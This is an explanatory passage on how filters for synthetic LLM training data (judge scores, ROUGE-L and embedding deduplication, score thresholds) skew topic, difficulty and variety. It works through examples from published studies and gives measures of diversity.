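### Topics and difficulty

The classes in the formula can also be topics. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT score the accuracy of 52,002 synthetic examples from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. The formula applies to a model judge like this one just as it does to a rule. The filter kept 17.7% of all examples but only 85 of the 718 coding examples (11.8%), so the share of coding fell by a third, from 1.38% to 0.92%.

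The 7-billion-parameter student trained on the filtered data matched or beat the one trained on the full set on 22 of 29 skills. It had no advantage on the other seven, including coding, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to the uneven filtering. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the student trained on filtered data scored slightly higher on the programming benchmark HumanEval (12.20 against 11.69).

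Filters that check answers shift the data towards easy questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and the model gets them right 90% of the time, while it gets the hard half right 5% of the time. With eight attempts per question, it averages 7.2 correct answers per easy question and 0.4 per hard one, so hard questions supply only 5% of the answers that pass. Keeping at most one correct answer per question raises their share to 25%, since about a third of the hard questions get at least one. Majority voting causes a similar shift.

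Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, studied models that train repeatedly on their own correct answers to maths problems. The self-generated data had fewer hard problems and shorter answers than the original training data, though the shorter answers may partly reflect how the models write. With only one or two attempts per question, three models ended up worse than after fine-tuning on the original data. With more attempts, they improved, but progress stopped after the third round.

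When Ding and colleagues added a reference solution for every question that the model had never answered correctly, results improved across the models and numbers of attempts they tested. This restored the hard questions but also supplied new correct solutions, so a better balance of easy and hard questions may explain only part of the gain.

### Removing near-duplicates

One common rule aims to increase variety. In the Self-Instruct pipeline, Wang and colleagues add a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. If the longest sequence of words that two instructions share in the same order has L words, and the instructions themselves have m and n words, then

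$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m + n}$$

"Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a story about the sea" have six words each and share five, so their similarity is 0.83 and the rule rejects the second instruction, although it is a different task. The rule accepts "Compose some verses on the ocean", which is nearly the same task as the first instruction, because the two share only the word "the" and have a similarity of 0.17.

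For two instructions of equal length, the similarity is the fraction of words that match. A 16-word instruction, about the average length in Wang and colleagues' data, therefore has to differ from every other 16-word instruction in at least five words.

The rule also becomes harder to satisfy as the pool grows. *SEDI-INSTRUCT* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) reports that the rule discards about half of the instructions. The paper raises the threshold to 0.85, which discards only about 20% and lets a 16-word instruction pass if three of its words differ from an existing instruction. Collecting 10,000 instructions then took 36% fewer requests to the teacher, close to the 37.5% expected from the pass rates (1 − 0.5/0.8).

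To make up for the extra repetition, Kim and colleagues sorted the instructions into 16 clusters and built each training batch from one instruction per cluster. They also replaced weak seed tasks during the run. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 30,164 instructions from each method:

| Benchmark | Self-Instruct, threshold 0.7 | SeDi-Instruct, threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (wins against GPT-4) | 4.6% | 5.4% |
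| MMLU (general knowledge) | 56.5% | 56.6% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| ARC (school science) | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| Average | 46.1 | 46.9 |

The paper reports an average relative gain of 5.2%. Most of it comes from AlpacaEval, where a rise of 0.8 points is a relative gain of 17%. The average score rose by only 0.8 points. The experiment shows that a pipeline can keep far more of its instructions without an obvious loss, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the looser threshold, because the batches and the seed tasks changed at the same time.

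Near-duplicate removal also passes some kinds of task more often than others. Kim and colleagues score each seed task by the share of the instructions generated from it that pass the filter. Seeds about completing a paragraph, writing a regular expression and sorting a list scored 0.59 to 0.62. Seeds about the harm of a stereotype, the cause of thunder and a recommendation letter scored 0.80 or 0.81. If a pool began with equal numbers of technical and open-ended tasks, pass rates of 61% and 81% would leave it 43% technical and 57% open-ended. The real gap in pass rates may be wider, because each prompt contains three seeds and all three get the same credit for the result.

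One likely reason is that the rule compares only instructions, while two sorting tasks differ mainly in their inputs, the lists to be sorted. SeDi-Instruct then removes the low-scoring seeds, which pushes the pool further from technical tasks. The student's scores on science and technology questions still rose slightly, from 47.5% to 49.3%, so this bias did no visible harm.

### Comparing meaning instead of words

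Comparing every pair of texts is slow, since a pool the size of Wang and colleagues' has about 1.4 billion pairs. CuratorKIT, the library by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, includes a faster method called MinHash. It breaks each text into overlapping runs of three characters and estimates what fraction of the runs found in either of two texts occur in both. It compares only texts whose short numerical summaries partly match.

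MinHash is still a comparison of surface form. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a dataset of prompts for image generators, avoids it because model-written prompts often share a template but differ in important details. Its alternative is an embedding model, a small neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is their cosine:

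$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. *Fine-T2I* counted two prompts as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.8, and kept about 5.6 million prompts.

Embeddings are better than word-overlap measures at catching paraphrases. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) tested several measures on reworded versions of problems from three benchmarks. In most cases, cosine similarity between embeddings separated the true pairs better than ROUGE-L or the other word-overlap measures.

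*Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) uses embeddings only to flag pairs of tasks with cosine similarity above 0.90, because high similarity doesn't prove that two tasks are the same. A language model then judges whether the tasks in each flagged pair are functionally identical. The pipeline merges confirmed pairs into groups and keeps one task from each. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C differ.

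There is little evidence that removing near-duplicates improves the student. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, found that removing the most similar 10% to 20% of synthetic examples did not harm core abilities. Removing the same number at random might not have harmed them either. The OpenThoughts experiments, which did control for size, found no clear trend.

### One threshold for every group

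Applying a single score cut-off to all the data removes a larger share of the groups that tend to score lower. Suppose a reward model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 7 for maths instructions and 6 for poetry. A cut-off of 7 keeps 50% of the maths and 16% of the poetry, which turns an even mix into 76% maths. Keeping the top-scoring half of each topic instead leaves the mix unchanged.

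Stoisser, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering*, compared the two approaches. The task was to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would raise, lower or not change the activity of another. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 48,000 reasoning traces, each ending in a prediction. The filter scored the model's uncertainty from how much repeated answers differed and how improbable the model found its own text, and kept the least uncertain 10%:

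| Selection | Correct predictions in the kept data | Unchanged genes that the kept data labels correctly |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 22% | 19% |
| random 10% | 22% | 19% |
| least uncertain 10% of each class | 25% | 19% |
| least uncertain 10% overall | 16% | 6% |

The overall cut-off did worse than random selection because it removed nearly all correct predictions of "unchanged", the most common true answer. These figures measure the training data, not a student model trained on it. Their exact values are uncertain because another table in the paper gives 42% for the full set and 45% for the selection by class.

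Stoisser and colleagues then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the selection by class. It got 57% of test questions right, compared with 48% after training on a random 10% of the data and 52% after training on all of it. They did not train a student on the overall selection, so how much it would harm the student is unknown.

Yu and colleagues avoided this imbalance by keeping only the best of 32 instructions from each of their 5,000 prompts. Each prompt used two seed tasks from one category, so the filter could not favour any category.

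Separate cut-offs for each group are a mistake when the groups really differ in quality. Suppose a teacher model writes 1,000 maths and 1,000 law examples, of which 90% and 20% are correct. With a perfect judge, keeping the best half of each group gives 500 correct maths examples, 200 correct law examples and 300 wrong law examples. Applying one standard to both groups keeps all 1,100 correct examples and no wrong ones, but only 18% of them are about law. A better way to raise that share is to generate more law examples or use a teacher that knows more law.

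### Ways to measure variety

Zhang and colleagues blamed lost answer variety for their filtered data's weaker results, but that kind of explanation needs a measurement. Each common measure captures only one aspect of variety:

| Measure | How to compute it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Task types | count the main verb and its object in each instruction | instructions without that structure |
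| Overlap with the seeds | find each instruction's highest ROUGE-L with a seed task | instructions that copy each other |
| Lengths and labels | count the examples in each length band or with each label | differences within a band or label |
| Unique word sequences | divide the number of distinct sequences by the total | the same idea in new words |
| Embedding distance | average 1 − cosine over all pairs | small changes that matter, such as a different number |

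Wang and colleagues counted verbs and objects in their dataset. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, covered only 14% of the instructions, which suggests a wide range of tasks. But the parser could extract a verb and object from only 26,559 of the 52,445 instructions, so the count leaves out about half of them.

A measure of variety is uninformative if the filter acts directly on the quantity being measured. Banerjee and colleagues reported that their filter for overused five-word sequences raised the share of sequences that were unique. Such a filter will almost always raise that share, whatever it does to the range of topics.

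The printed example of a removed duplicate is a conversation about Donald Trump's presidency in which the assistant begins "I'd be happy to help with that!" The conversation that was kept is about digital platforms, and both users begin with "I've been thinking a lot about". The filter therefore probably removed the first conversation because of the assistant's stock phrase, not because its topic was repeated. If the teacher used such phrases more often on some topics, the filter would remove more examples on those topics.

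The Vendi score estimates how many truly different texts a set contains. It starts with a table of the similarities between all pairs of texts, divided by the number of texts. If λ_i are the eigenvalues of that table, the score is

$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is 1 if all 16 answers are identical and 16 if they are all completely different. If 12 answers are copies of one text and 4 are copies of an unrelated one, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is about 1.75, which is lower than 2 because one text is more common than the other.

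### The variety of the student's own outputs

The measures above can describe the variety of the training data, but the variety of the student's outputs matters more. Few experiments change only the filter and then measure those outputs.

Mitchell (2026) ran the most direct test in *No Model Required*. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 80 long documents on 40 topics, a filter chose 40 of them, and Mitchell fine-tuned the model on those. The fine-tuned model then wrote the next 80 documents, and the process repeated for six generations. Every version trained on 40 documents per generation, with the unfiltered version's 40 chosen at random.

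The main filter scores each document by how soon its text becomes new. At each word i, the code finds the length Λ_i of the shortest sequence starting there that has not already occurred in the document. For a document of n words, the score is

$$\hat{H} = \frac{n \log_2 n}{\sum_i \Lambda_i}$$

A word that has not occurred before gives a length of 1. If the next four words have already occurred together but the next five have not, the length is 5. Repetitive documents have long sequences and low scores. The filter kept the 10 highest-scoring documents in each of four subject areas, because some kinds of writing naturally score higher than others. After six generations, the students' outputs differed from those of the unfiltered version as follows:

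| Filter keeps documents with | Unique three-word sequences | Vocabulary | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| the highest score | +42% | +30% | −19% |
| the least compressible text | +17% | +17% | −7% |
| the most uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions | +7% (not significant) | +4% (not significant) | −3% (not significant) |
| the fewest repeated four-word sequences | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |

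Surprisingly, the rule that targeted repetition directly had no effect. This may be because the code had already cut every training document, in all versions, at the point where four-word repetition began, so even the unfiltered version had some protection against repetition and the rule had less to remove.

The best filter slowed the decline in variety but did not stop it. The final score was 0.79 without a filter and 1.43 with the best one. If the scored texts had 1,500 words, as in Mitchell's method, these scores mean that new text appeared after about 13 words without a filter and about 7 with it. The 40 documents that the filter picked from the original model's output averaged 3.98, which corresponds to fewer than 3 words.

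Each version was a single chain of models, so the reported significance reflects differences between documents, not between training runs. The main filter, the uncertainty filter and no filter ranked in the same order with a smaller Llama model, so the ranking is less likely to be due to chance.

The extra variety did not make the models more capable. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 72.9% to about 65% whether the training data went through the main filter, the uncertainty filter or no filter, and scores on MMLU and school maths problems hardly differed. A model judge rated the model trained with the main filter slightly higher for following instructions, at 3.23 out of 5 compared with 3.00 for the model trained on unfiltered data.

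A filter can also reduce variety. According to Mitchell, Yanzhu Guo and co-workers found in 2024 that keeping only text a classifier labelled linguistically acceptable made variety decline faster, because the classifier favoured conventional sentences.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety Olmo 3 models lost in training, though they did not test filters. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and computed the average embedding distance between them. Supervised fine-tuning on 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teachers removed 62% of the base model's variety. The version of Olmo 3 that answers directly started from this reasoning model and was fine-tuned on 2.2 million examples from more sources. After that fine-tuning, it had 38% less variety than the base model, so the broader data seems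 to have restored some variety. The two datasets also differed in format and tasks, so the number of teachers may not be the cause.

On some tasks, measuring variety by word sequences instead of embeddings would have led to the opposite conclusion. For story writing, the reasoning model's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories used more varied wording but were more alike in content.

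Losing variety is an improvement when the lost answers were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using only correct answers. On IFEval, 83% of the loss remained, so the model had narrowed its range of correct answers. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the lost variety had been among wrong programs.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that fine-tuning on data from several teacher models can maintain the variety of a student's vocabulary. Filtering can skew this mix because teachers' outputs differ in length, phrasing and formatting. If a rule passes 90% of one teacher's examples and 30% of another's, an even mix becomes 75/25, so pass rates are worth logging by teacher as well as by topic and label.
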